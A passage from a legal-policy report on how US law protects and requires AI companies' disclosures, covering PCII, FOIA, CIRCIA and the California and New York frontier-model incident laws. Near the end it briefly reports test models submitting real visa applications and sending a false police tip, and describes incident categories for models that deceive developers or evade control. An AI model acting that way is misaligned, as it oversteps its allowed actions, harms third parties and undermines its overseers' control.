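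OpenAI discovered after the shooting that Van Rootselaar had evaded the ban with a second account, and gave that account to the police. On 26 February it announced "immediate steps" in response to the killings (CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for reports by AI companies.

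OpenAI has, however, contested efforts to obtain or release the records. The province said in September that the company had refused to give it the chats. In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order by British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In November, it asked the California court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits and keep the chats sealed, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). That request led to Judge Corley's ruling on the Stored Communications Act. She ordered most of the chats released on 8 December, but let the parties propose keeping conversations about weapons and explosives under seal.

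A lower threshold for calling the police might save lives, but it would also send officers to the homes of novelists, people in distress and teenagers making bad jokes. The exceptions in § 2702 permit a company to report a user but do not require it to, so a company that wants consistent decisions has to write its own criteria. Those criteria should probably cover cases where a user has described violence without naming a date.

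### When does a company become the government's agent?

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If an AI company reads a user's chats for its own reasons and reports what it finds, the amendment generally does not apply to the company's search. But if officials direct or strongly encourage the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. A warrantless search could then be unconstitutional, and prosecutors might be unable to use the results.

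This matters only if users have Fourth Amendment rights in their chats. Courts once generally held that people lose those rights in information they give to a business. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the Supreme Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. In June 2026 the Court went further and held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that a geofence warrant served on Google involved a search (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Conversations with a chatbot can reveal at least as much as a person's movements, so the case for protecting chats is strong. The Perkins Coie panel warned that the case could be weaker when a user relies on third-party plug-ins or several layers of AI agents, because more companies may see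 the data.

For the 400 accounts, the company's routine misuse monitoring is probably a private search. Courts have mostly taken that view of email providers that scan for child abuse images, even though federal law requires them to report any they find. That changes if the FBI asks the company to search every customer's chats for the name of an electricity company. An American customer caught up in that search would have Fourth Amendment rights, though members of a foreign hacking group abroad probably would not.

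General advice from the government is harder to classify. The September 2026 advisory on distillation, for example, urged AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts. A company that was already doing so to protect itself has a good argument that it was not acting for the government. That argument would be weaker if the company began scanning only after an official pressed it to.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed. If *Wilson* applies to chatbots, an officer might need a warrant to read a conversation that only a filter had examined, even if the company sent it lawfully. The company can reduce this risk by having an employee review the relevant messages before disclosing them, and by asking for a warrant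 whenever an agency wants it to search for more.

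## What protects disclosures that are not threat indicators?

An AI company can protect many other security documents by submitting them to DHS as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), if they concern the security of critical infrastructure. When it gives them to another agency, it must rely mainly on FOIA's exemption for confidential business information and on criminal penalties for officials who leak. Those laws keep the documents from the public but don't stop regulators from using them.

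A company might want to show an agency its security architecture, which describes how its networks and access controls fit together. It might also want to share a red-team report on how testers attacked a system or tried to misuse a model, or an account of where it stores model weights and who can access them. Any part of these documents that describes a vulnerability could be a threat indicator. Most of the rest describes normal operations, so the 2015 Act generally does not protect it.

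### How does a document become PCII?

Congress created PCII in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 (the 2002 Act), codified at 6 U.S.C. §§ 671–674 (U.S. Code, 2024). The detailed rules are in 6 C.F.R. Part 29 (eCFR, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, 2006). As of mid-July 2026, DHS had not amended them since December 2022. The 2002 Act has no end date, so it will still apply if the 2015 Act lapses on 11 December.

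To qualify, information must not be customarily public, and it must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or a "protected system". The rules expressly include security testing, risk evaluations and recovery plans. The security architecture, the account of weight storage and a report on testers' attempts to break into a server are all the right kind of document. A report on whether a model gives useful advice about making a pathogen is a poor fit, because it concerns what the model can do rather than how well a system resists attack.

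The company must send the document to the PCII Program Office, which is part of CISA, or to a federal employee whom the programme's manager has designated. DHS is the only agency the 2002 Act covers, so a document emailed straight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is not PCII. But a designee may work for another agency, so CISA could authorise someone at the center to accept submissions without new legislation. The office can also pass PCII to the center, and it stays protected there.

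The submission must be voluntary, meaning that DHS did not use legal powers to obtain it. The U.S. Code also excludes information that someone submitted or relied on "as a basis for making licensing or permitting determinations", or during regulatory proceedings. DHS's rules apply this exclusion only to information that DHS itself received in such a process. The Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, objected that a company could therefore label pollution data as PCII even if the Environmental Protection Agency required it. The 2002 Act limits the effect of such labeling, because a submission to DHS does not satisfy another agency's reporting requirement, and that agency may still use what it obtains under its own powers.

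The DHS reading carries a different risk for an AI company. If the Commerce Department relied on a red-team report in deciding whether to grant an export licence, a plaintiff could point out that the statute's exclusion does not mention DHS and argue that the report was never "voluntary". Courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute since a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

The company must mark the document with an "express statement" that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the 2002 Act. Someone with authority must also sign a certification that the information is not customarily public. The company can submit by phone, but CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection* requires a written statement within 15 calendar days.

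Protection starts when the office receives a proper submission, before anyone has decided whether it qualifies. If the paperwork is defective, the office has 30 days to tell the company, which then has 30 days to fix it. If the office doubts that the content qualifies, the company gets 30 days to explain. The company can withdraw the document at any time before the final decision, and it can choose whether the office returns or destroys a rejected document. Once the office has validated a document, it can remove the protection only if the company asks or if the information was customarily public when submitted.

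### What does PCII status prevent?

Federal agencies must withhold PCII from FOIA requesters, and state and local governments that receive it may not release it under their own records laws. Submitting a document does not waive privilege or trade secret protection.

Agencies may use PCII to secure infrastructure, analyse threats and issue warnings that conceal the source. They may not use it for any "collateral regulatory" purpose without written consent from both the company and the programme's manager. This protects the company more than the equivalent rule for indicators, which covers only "lawful" activities. If the security architecture revealed careless handling of users' data, the FTC could not cite the document in an enforcement action. However, the rules do not define "collateral", and an agency that sets security standards might argue that setting them is a way of securing infrastructure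 and therefore not collateral.

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) has less protection from prosecutors than threat indicators do. Prosecutors may use indicators only for listed crimes, which do not include export control violations, but they may use PCII to investigate or prosecute any crime. Officials may also give PCII to Congress and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

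If a company submits PCII in good faith, nobody may use it "directly" in a civil case without the company's consent. Users suing over a stolen conversation could not show a jury the security architecture the company submitted. They could still question the engineers who built the system, because the 2002 Act does not restrict independently obtained information. The same rule lets agencies act on what their own inspectors find and preserves legally protected whistleblowing by federal employees.

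An official who knowingly discloses PCII without authority must be fired and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The company cannot sue to enforce any of these rules because § 674 creates no private right of action.

The 2002 Act protects a document after a company has submitted it but, unlike the 2015 Act, does not shield the company from liability for submitting it or authorise disclosures that the Stored Communications Act forbids. The company therefore needs to edit a red-team report that quotes real users' conversations before submitting it.

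### Does PCII status protect the company's own copy?

Submitting a document to DHS does not make every copy of it secret. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition asked Santa Clara County for its digital map of land parcels. The county refused, and later argued that federal law barred the release because DHS had validated the map as PCII. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2009), a state appeals court rejected that argument because the 2002 Act protects PCII that a government body has received, whereas the county had submitted the map. The county's own copy therefore remained an ordinary public record.

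McAdams also pointed out that the county's argument would have restricted its use of its own map to the purposes in the 2002 Act. The opinion cited a commentator's warning that a submitter cannot use DHS as a "black hole" for information that would otherwise have become public, according to AECCafe's *Appeals Court Rejects Santa Clara County's Basemap Data Sale*. The county weakened its separate public safety argument by selling the map to 18 purchasers, which the trial court took as a sign that security had not been an overriding concern (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *California court orders release county map data*).

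Public records laws do not generally apply to a private AI company's files, so the case is relevant to the company mainly by analogy. If the company gives the same security architecture directly to a city that buys its services, the 2002 Act probably does not protect the city's copy, because that copy did not come from DHS.

The protection is less clear in lawsuits. DHS's rules extend the ban on use in civil cases to drafts and copies that the submitter keeps, including during discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. That seems to conflict with the reasoning in the Santa Clara case, although that case concerned a different part of the statute. A plaintiff could argue that DHS went further than Congress did, and that a company should not be able to hide its internal records by submitting them to DHS. The text of the rule supports the company, but a court might not apply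 it to documents written long before anyone considered submitting them.

### Are an AI company's systems critical infrastructure?

Some AI companies probably count as critical infrastructure, although AI has no sector of its own. The statutory definition covers systems and assets "so vital" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy separately divides infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and information technology, and assigns an agency to each. Data centres are not designated as a sector either, so no agency is responsible for leading the response when someone attacks them, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

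Information can qualify as PCII without a designation if it concerns a system that meets the definition of critical infrastructure, or a "protected system" that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility. Protected systems include software and stored data. If a hospital network or an electricity company relies on a model for its daily operations, the servers that run the model have a good claim to qualify. The AI company should name those customers in its submission and explain what would happen to them if the service stopped.

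The claim is weaker for a server that only stores the weights of an unreleased model, because its failure would not affect services such as hospitals. Thieves who copied the weights might do serious harm with them, but theft does not incapacitate or destroy the server, and those are the two events the definition considers. The company could reply that the rules also cover information about potential attacks on infrastructure, and that a stolen model could help someone carry one out. That argument is plausible for a model with strong hacking abilities but weak for most others.

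Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the government to protect AI as a sector. It argues that only a few companies build the models other sectors depend on, so a flaw in one model can spread to the software built on it. If the President designated AI as a sector, the government could choose a lead agency and define which companies belong, the group notes. Those companies would also get access to federal security services and threat intelligence, often for free, according to CyberScoop. For PCII, the main effect of the designation would be to settle most of the doubt about whether those companies qualify.

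Although that question is unsettled, CISA announced a more detailed incident form on 9 November 2026 and encouraged organisations that have no duty to report to use it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the information they submit "can be protected" as PCII. This could help an AI company whose report goes beyond indicators, for example by explaining why managers put off a repair. But protection may not be automatic, so the company should still supply the express statement and certification.

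Outsiders cannot easily check how CISA has treated AI companies' submissions, because the 2002 Act keeps submitters' identities confidential. A company with a reasonable claim loses little by submitting a document, since it is protected while the office decides whether it qualifies.

### What if a document does not qualify as PCII?

The main fallback is FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. It became easier to use after *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme, and the trial court ordered the release because the department had not proved that it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps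 it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so an AI company should get one in writing before it hands over the account of weight storage. It should also restrict who sees the document internally. It would struggle to claim the exemption for a security architecture it had already described in a public white paper.

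Exemption 4 covers information "obtained from a person", which generally excludes what the government produces itself. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests a model and writes a report, the exemption may cover the technical details the company supplied but not the center's findings.

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties match those for leaking PCII. Courts have read the Act as covering at least as much as Exemption 4, so an agency generally cannot choose to release exempt business information. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, but they can ask a court to block an unlawful release.

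A testing agreement can fill some of the remaining gaps. In August 2024 the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement did not include the text of the agreements, so it does not show what the institute promised about confidentiality. Such an agreement can specify who may see the material, where the government will store it and when it must delete it. It can also supply the assurance of privacy that *Argus Leader* left uncertain.

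However, the center cannot create a new FOIA exemption by contract. It could use a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract for which Congress has written a confidentiality rule. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, a federal laboratory may withhold certain results of the joint research for up to five years, even if the government produced them. This protects a red-team report written by the center more strongly than Exemption 4 does.

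| Protection | Public records requests | Use by regulators | Civil lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCII | Agencies must withhold | Barred for "collateral" purposes | No direct use without consent |
| Exemption 4 | Agencies may withhold | No limit | No protection |
| Trade Secrets Act | Generally turns "may withhold" into "must" | No limit | No protection from a court order |
| Testing agreement | Helps only if a statute also applies | Depends on the terms and on which agencies signed | Does not bind other parties |

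A company that mainly worries about a newspaper or competitor getting its information can probably rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, but a company worried about its own regulator has much more reason to submit the information through the PCII office.

### What is known about confidentiality under the 2026 framework?

The administration has not published the voluntary framework that followed President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI, so very little is public about what protects disclosures that are not threat indicators. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says that under the order, developers of the most capable models may have to plan for up to 30 days of government access before release and for a classified benchmarking process. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening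 Cybersecurity Defenses* describes the roles the order gave to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Outsiders do not know which of these agencies keeps a company's documents, for how long, or whether it may pass them to the Commerce Department.

Existing law provides some protection regardless of the framework's terms. FOIA exempts properly classified information, which should cover classified test results, and a separate statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act apply to confidential business documents at the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Material that a company gives only to the Treasury or the NSA is not PCII unless the official who receives it is a PCII designee. A company that gives documents to CISA can request PCII status by sending them to the PCII office with the usual statement and certification.

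Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the order imposes no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, which supports treating companies' submissions as voluntary. But critics already call the framework licensing in practice. If a court agreed with them, the licensing exclusion might remove PCII protection from a red-team report that officials used to decide whether a model could go on sale.

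Classification and the business exemptions also don't stop regulators from using the information a developer discloses. Since Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, a developer has good reason to ask for a written limit on regulatory use before submitting a report on its model's most dangerous abilities.

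## Would mandatory federal incident reporting cover AI companies?

Under CIRCIA, large AI developers would probably have to report serious attacks on their own systems to CISA, but this duty had not begun as of 10 November 2026, when CISA's final rule was still under White House review. Even after the rule takes effect, a developer would not normally have to report that someone had used its model to attack somebody else. CIRCIA protects reports from use in court more strongly than the 2015 Act protects indicators, and its protections also cover companies that report voluntarily.

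### What does CIRCIA require?

Under 6 U.S.C. § 681b, a "covered entity" must report a "covered cyber incident" to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. A covered developer that discovers an intruder on Friday morning has until Monday morning to report, even if the intruder got in months earlier. A covered entity must also report any ransomware payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too minor to count as a covered cyber incident.

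Under the U.S. Code, an incident report must include the affected systems, the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited, the defences in place, the categories of information taken and anything that identifies the attackers, where the company has that information. The company must preserve relevant data and send updates until it has resolved the incident. A law firm or security contractor may file the report, but the company remains responsible for it.

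If CISA has reason to believe a company failed to report, the agency's director can ask the company for information. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The proposed rule would also let CISA refer a company to the officials who decide whether to suspend it from federal contracts, which might worry a developer with government customers more than the subpoena would.

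### Why is the rule late?

CISA published its proposed rule on 4 April 2024. The agency estimated that the rule might cover 316,000 entities by 2033 and cost them about $1.4 billion (Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*). Including the government's costs, the estimated total was more than $2.6 billion, and CISA expected over 200,000 reports (King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024)).

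Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules, Mascellino reports. CISA had defended the proposal's breadth in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), arguing that Congress had already limited which incidents it could make companies report. If it also covered only a narrow group of companies, it would receive too few reports to spot trends and warn others. That is a fair argument for covering many companies, but it does not address the complaint that some would have to report the same attack to several agencies.

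Congress gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, and CISA missed that deadline in October 2025. It had already moved its target to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA then planned town halls for March 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule* called the first regulatory action on CIRCIA in nearly two years. A DHS shutdown disrupted the schedule (SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026)). In May, CISA announced new dates and asked for comments on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal.

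In late September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the White House had often cleared draft rules within a few weeks, but this review had lasted almost six weeks by 10 November.

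The draft final rule is not public, so a company can only use the 2024 proposal to check whether it would be covered. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warns that the final rule could materially change the scope, although the statute sets the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

### Which AI companies would have to report?

The proposal would require a company to report if it is in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and either exceeds a size limit or meets a sector-specific criterion.

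The test for being "in" a sector is much easier to meet than the test for owning critical infrastructure. CISA thinks the overwhelming majority of organisations are in at least one sector, and gives law firms, advertising firms and think tanks as examples of those that generally are not. An AI company therefore does not have to settle whether its systems are critical infrastructure, a question that is central to PCII protection. A company that sells access to software running on its servers would struggle to argue that it is outside the information technology sector.

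The size limit is the Small Business Administration's standard for the company's industry, which counts either employees or annual revenue. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) contains the sector criteria. A company meets the information technology criteria if it does any of the following:

- knowingly provides or supports hardware, software, systems or services for the federal government
- develops and still sells, licenses or maintains software with certain kinds of privileged access or security function, or software that directly depends on such a component
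- makes, sells or integrates components for industrial control systems and similar technology
- performs functions related to internet domain names

| Company | Size test | Sector criteria | Would it have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developer with thousands of employees | Met | Also met if it sells to federal agencies | Yes |
| Start-up with 15 employees and a writing assistant | Not met | Possibly met, through a software dependency | Unclear |
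| Start-up with 15 employees and an AI agent that administers customers' computers | Not met | Probably met, because of the agent's access | Probably |
| Large cloud company that hosts AI models | Met | Usually met too | Yes, for incidents it suffers itself |

The result for **the large developer** is the most certain because it depends only on size. Narrower software criteria would not change it, but it might change if CISA raised the size limit far enough.

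A small developer could qualify through a single small contract, because the criterion for federal suppliers has no minimum value. The software criterion is harder to apply. An agent that runs commands with administrator privileges fits it well. A writing assistant has no such privileges itself, but it might depend on a component that controls access to data. The wording on dependencies, read literally, could cover a great deal of ordinary software, so it is an obvious candidate for narrowing.

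A small developer with no government customers might not have to report the theft of valuable model weights. CISA explained that the rule could cover a company that holds "sensitive intellectual property" whose compromise could seriously harm national or economic security. Weights may fit that description, but CISA offered it as part of the reasoning for its criteria, so fitting it would not by itself bring a company under the rule.

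**The cloud host** must report only incidents that it suffers itself. If attackers exploit a flaw in the host's service and copy an AI developer's weights, the developer must report, because unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider is reportable however small the loss. The host probably must report too, since the attackers broke into its systems. If the attackers instead used a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, only the developer would have to report, because the host's service would have worked normally.

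Companies with government contracts may have other reporting duties. Pending rules would require contractors to report breaches involving "controlled unclassified information" within 72 hours (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*). CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it must send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time and CISA has an agreement with that agency.

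### Which incidents would a developer have to report?

The proposal requires a report only when an incident is "substantial", which means that it leads to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver services
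- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud, hosting or managed service provider, or through the supply chain

CIRCIA would require reports only after harm occurs, whereas the 2015 Act also covers threats that have not yet caused any. CIRCIA would therefore miss many of the early warnings that voluntary sharing is meant to spread.

An AI company would almost certainly have to report the theft of its model weights. CISA's examples of substantial incidents include the intentional, unauthorised removal of sensitive data, such as by copying files to a flash drive or an online storage account, so theft by an employee could count. CISA would also consider the type, volume and sensitivity of the data, and a leading developer has few files more sensitive than the weights of its best model.

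Companies usually would not have to report a failed theft. CISA lists blocked phishing emails, failed logins, routine scanning and stolen passwords stopped by a second login check as events that typically need not be reported. But an intruder who keeps access would typically cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, and even brief access could be reportable if the intruder reached an administrator's credentials. A developer might therefore have to report a break-in before it knows whether anyone copied the weights.

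If the thief threatens to publish the weights and the developer pays to prevent it, the 24-hour deadline for ransom payments probably applies too. The definition of a ransomware attack covers malicious code "or another digital mechanism" that an attacker uses to compromise the confidentiality of data and extort money.

A developer would usually not have to report **an attacker's use of its model against others**. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, Anthropic's systems kept working and none of its data was taken. The organisations that the attackers broke into suffered the loss, and CIRCIA would require any of them that met its tests to report. They might not know that the attacker had used an AI model, so CISA could receive several reports and still miss the connection that Anthropic could see.

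CISA could not use a subpoena to get that evidence from the developer. The subpoena power applies to a company that appears to have suffered a covered incident and failed to report it, and the developer would not have suffered one. CISA would have to ask the developer for help, and the developer could refuse.

The result changes if attackers tamper with the model itself, for example by altering an update to an AI agent so that it gives them access to customers' networks. The developer has then lost the integrity of its own system, and customers that meet the tests must report the access as a supply chain compromise.

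**A distillation campaign** would also often not have to be reported. A cyber incident must actually jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority", which is hard to show when a distiller has collected only ordinary answers. The exclusion for breaches of consumer terms is part of the definition of a threat. The definition of an incident does not refer to it, so the exclusion does not decide the question here.

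Some campaigns could still qualify. If distillers used jailbreaks to extract hidden reasoning on a large scale, the developer would have a good argument that it had lost confidential information. Whether the loss was "substantial" would depend on how much they took and how sensitive it was. If their requests made the service unavailable to other customers for hours, the developer might have to report the disruption even if the distillers had learned nothing secret.

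In the example of the 400 accounts, the company might therefore not have to tell CISA about the malware, the distillation or the biological weapon plan. Whether it had to report anything would depend on how far the group got with the stolen employee login.

The final rule is unlikely to do much to change that. Section 681b sets minimum conditions for a covered incident, and CISA accepts that it can require more serious harm than Congress did, but not less. CISA can add AI developers to the rule or remove them from it, but Congress would have to change the law before the agency could require reports of misuse that leaves the developer's own systems unharmed.

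### How does CIRCIA protect a report?

Section 681e of the U.S. Code gives incident reports much the same protection as cyber threat indicators against FOIA and state records requests, and against the loss of privilege or trade secret status. The rules on regulators and courts differ more.

Suppose thieves copy a developer's model weights and users' conversations, and the developer's incident report reveals that the server was badly secured. CIRCIA bars the FTC from using information obtained "solely" through that report to regulate the developer, including by bringing an enforcement action. The 2015 Act's similar rule covers only "lawful activities", but CIRCIA's has no such limit, so the FTC could not get around it by arguing that the poor security was unlawful. The FTC could still act on customers' complaints, news stories or its own investigation.

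The bar does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Companies have asked for this kind of harmonisation because it would save them from reporting twice. But they would lose some of their protection, since each regulator that accepts the CISA report could then use it against them.

The bar on regulatory use also protects fewer companies than the 2015 Act's bar. It covers "the covered entity or entity that made a ransom payment", which most naturally means the company whose incident the report describes. If a cloud host's report mentioned a weakness in an AI developer's model, the developer might have no protection. Reports, like indicators, may also inform new security regulations.

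A court must promptly dismiss any suit that is based solely on a company's submission of a required report. Users can still sue over the theft of their conversations, but nobody may demand the report in discovery or introduce it as evidence in any court or regulatory proceeding. The same applies to drafts, emails and other documents that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report.

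This protection closes a gap in the 2015 Act, which does not stop plaintiffs from using a shared warning as evidence. It does not cover the underlying facts. A plaintiff could still ask for server logs, because they existed before the report, and for a technical investigation that managers ordered to repair the system, because it had another purpose. A careful company will write its CIRCIA drafts separately from its internal analysis.

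Agencies may use a report to investigate or prosecute any offence arising out of the incident, a broader range than the listed crimes for which they may use shared threat indicators. If a foreign buyer obtained stolen weights, prosecutors could probably use the report to build an export control case. But as § 681e is worded, they could not introduce the report itself at trial and would need other evidence.

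CISA must give the information to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. When it warns infrastructure companies or the public, it must conceal the identity of the victim who reported.

CIRCIA gives an AI company less authority to disclose users' messages than the 2015 Act does, because CIRCIA does not permit or require any disclosure that the Stored Communications Act forbids. If the attackers planned the theft in a chat with the company's model, the company would need an exception under the Stored Communications Act to include their messages in its report. While the 2015 Act remains in force, the company could instead send the parts that qualify as indicators under that Act.

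Section 681e refers to reports submitted to CISA. A company that uses the exception to avoid filing twice, and reports to another agency instead, may have to rely on that agency's confidentiality rules, so it has reason to check them.

### What if a company reports voluntarily?

Any company may report a cyber incident that CIRCIA does not require it to report, and a company filing a required report may add information voluntarily. Under § 681c, the protections in § 681e apply to these voluntary submissions "in the same manner and to the same extent" as to required reports. A small developer that the rule does not cover could report a theft of its weights and keep the report out of its customers' lawsuits.

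The provision covers only cyber incidents and ransom payments. A break-in counts as an incident even if the harm was not substantial, but a blocked login attempt does not, because the definition excludes dangers that never materialised. A distillation campaign that collected only ordinary answers may not qualify either. In those two cases, the company would need to rely on the 2015 Act or PCII.

The duty to report doesn't begin until the final rule, but nothing in § 681c delays voluntary reporting. The FOIA exemption and the ban on using reports as evidence therefore seem to apply to a voluntary report made today. The bar on lawsuits over the report is less certain to apply, because it protects reports submitted in line with a rule that does not yet exist. Mascellino notes that CISA's November announcement of its new incident form did not mention CIRCIA. A company using the form now should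 state that it is reporting under § 681c and also request PCII protection.

### What does a company lose by waiting for a subpoena?

CISA must ask for information before it can issue a subpoena, and a company that answers the request gets the same protections as if it had reported on time. If the company doesn't answer adequately and CISA issues a subpoena, the company loses its main protection against regulators. Under § 681d of the U.S. Code, CISA's director may pass the subpoenaed information to the Attorney General or a regulator if the facts may justify a prosecution or an enforcement action. The FTC could then use the company's account of its badly secured server against the company.

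The other protections are also doubtful for answers to a subpoena. The FOIA exemption, the privilege rule and the ban on use as evidence cover required and voluntary reports, but § 681e does not mention subpoena answers. The company could invoke FOIA's Exemption 4 instead, but that would not keep the answers out of a customer's lawsuit.

An AI developer could end up in this position in good faith, for example if it decided that a distillation campaign had not caused a substantial loss and CISA disagreed. The director must consider how hard it was to tell whether a covered incident had occurred, and whether the company had dealt with CISA before. A developer that decides not to report should record its reasons, and it should answer within the 72 hours if CISA asks about the campaign.

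## How confidential are mandatory AI incident reports?

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests, but neither stops regulators from acting on a report or plaintiffs from using it as evidence against the developer. A report filed under either law therefore has much weaker protection than a CIRCIA report about the same event.

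### Who must report, and what counts?

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The terms below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Both apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

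| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
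| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but neither law sets a penalty if they don't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's original penalties were ten times higher.

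A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which both laws define in the same way:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control
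- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone suffers harm, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also notes. A developer whose weights are stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft to either state unless it leads to an injury or a catastrophe. California's wording looks deliberate, because SB 53 also contains a broader definition, in its whistleblower protections, that includes thefts of weights that cause "damage to, or loss of, property".

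The definition also weakens the 24-hour deadline. If a developer learns that thieves plan to use its stolen model in an attack tomorrow, the danger is imminent, but the theft is not yet a critical safety incident because it has not injured anyone.

Many strange failures also fall outside both laws. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes both cases. Neither injured anyone, so they would probably be reportable only if the model had also deceived Anthropic to get around its controls.

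Federal agencies have begun to ask for reports like these. That month the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls, with channels for reporting incidents and near misses. The 2015 Act would protect such a report only if it describes a cybersecurity threat or a vulnerability. A report about an agent that broke into another company's servers would qualify, but a report about one that filled in the wrong government form probably would not.

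### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

Both laws appear to have survived so far. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, discusses how California should implement SB 53 and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California also has a working portal for confidential reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

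Congress could still override these state laws. A House draft from June would block state laws on AI development for three years and extend the 2015 Act through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

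### Who can see and use a state report?

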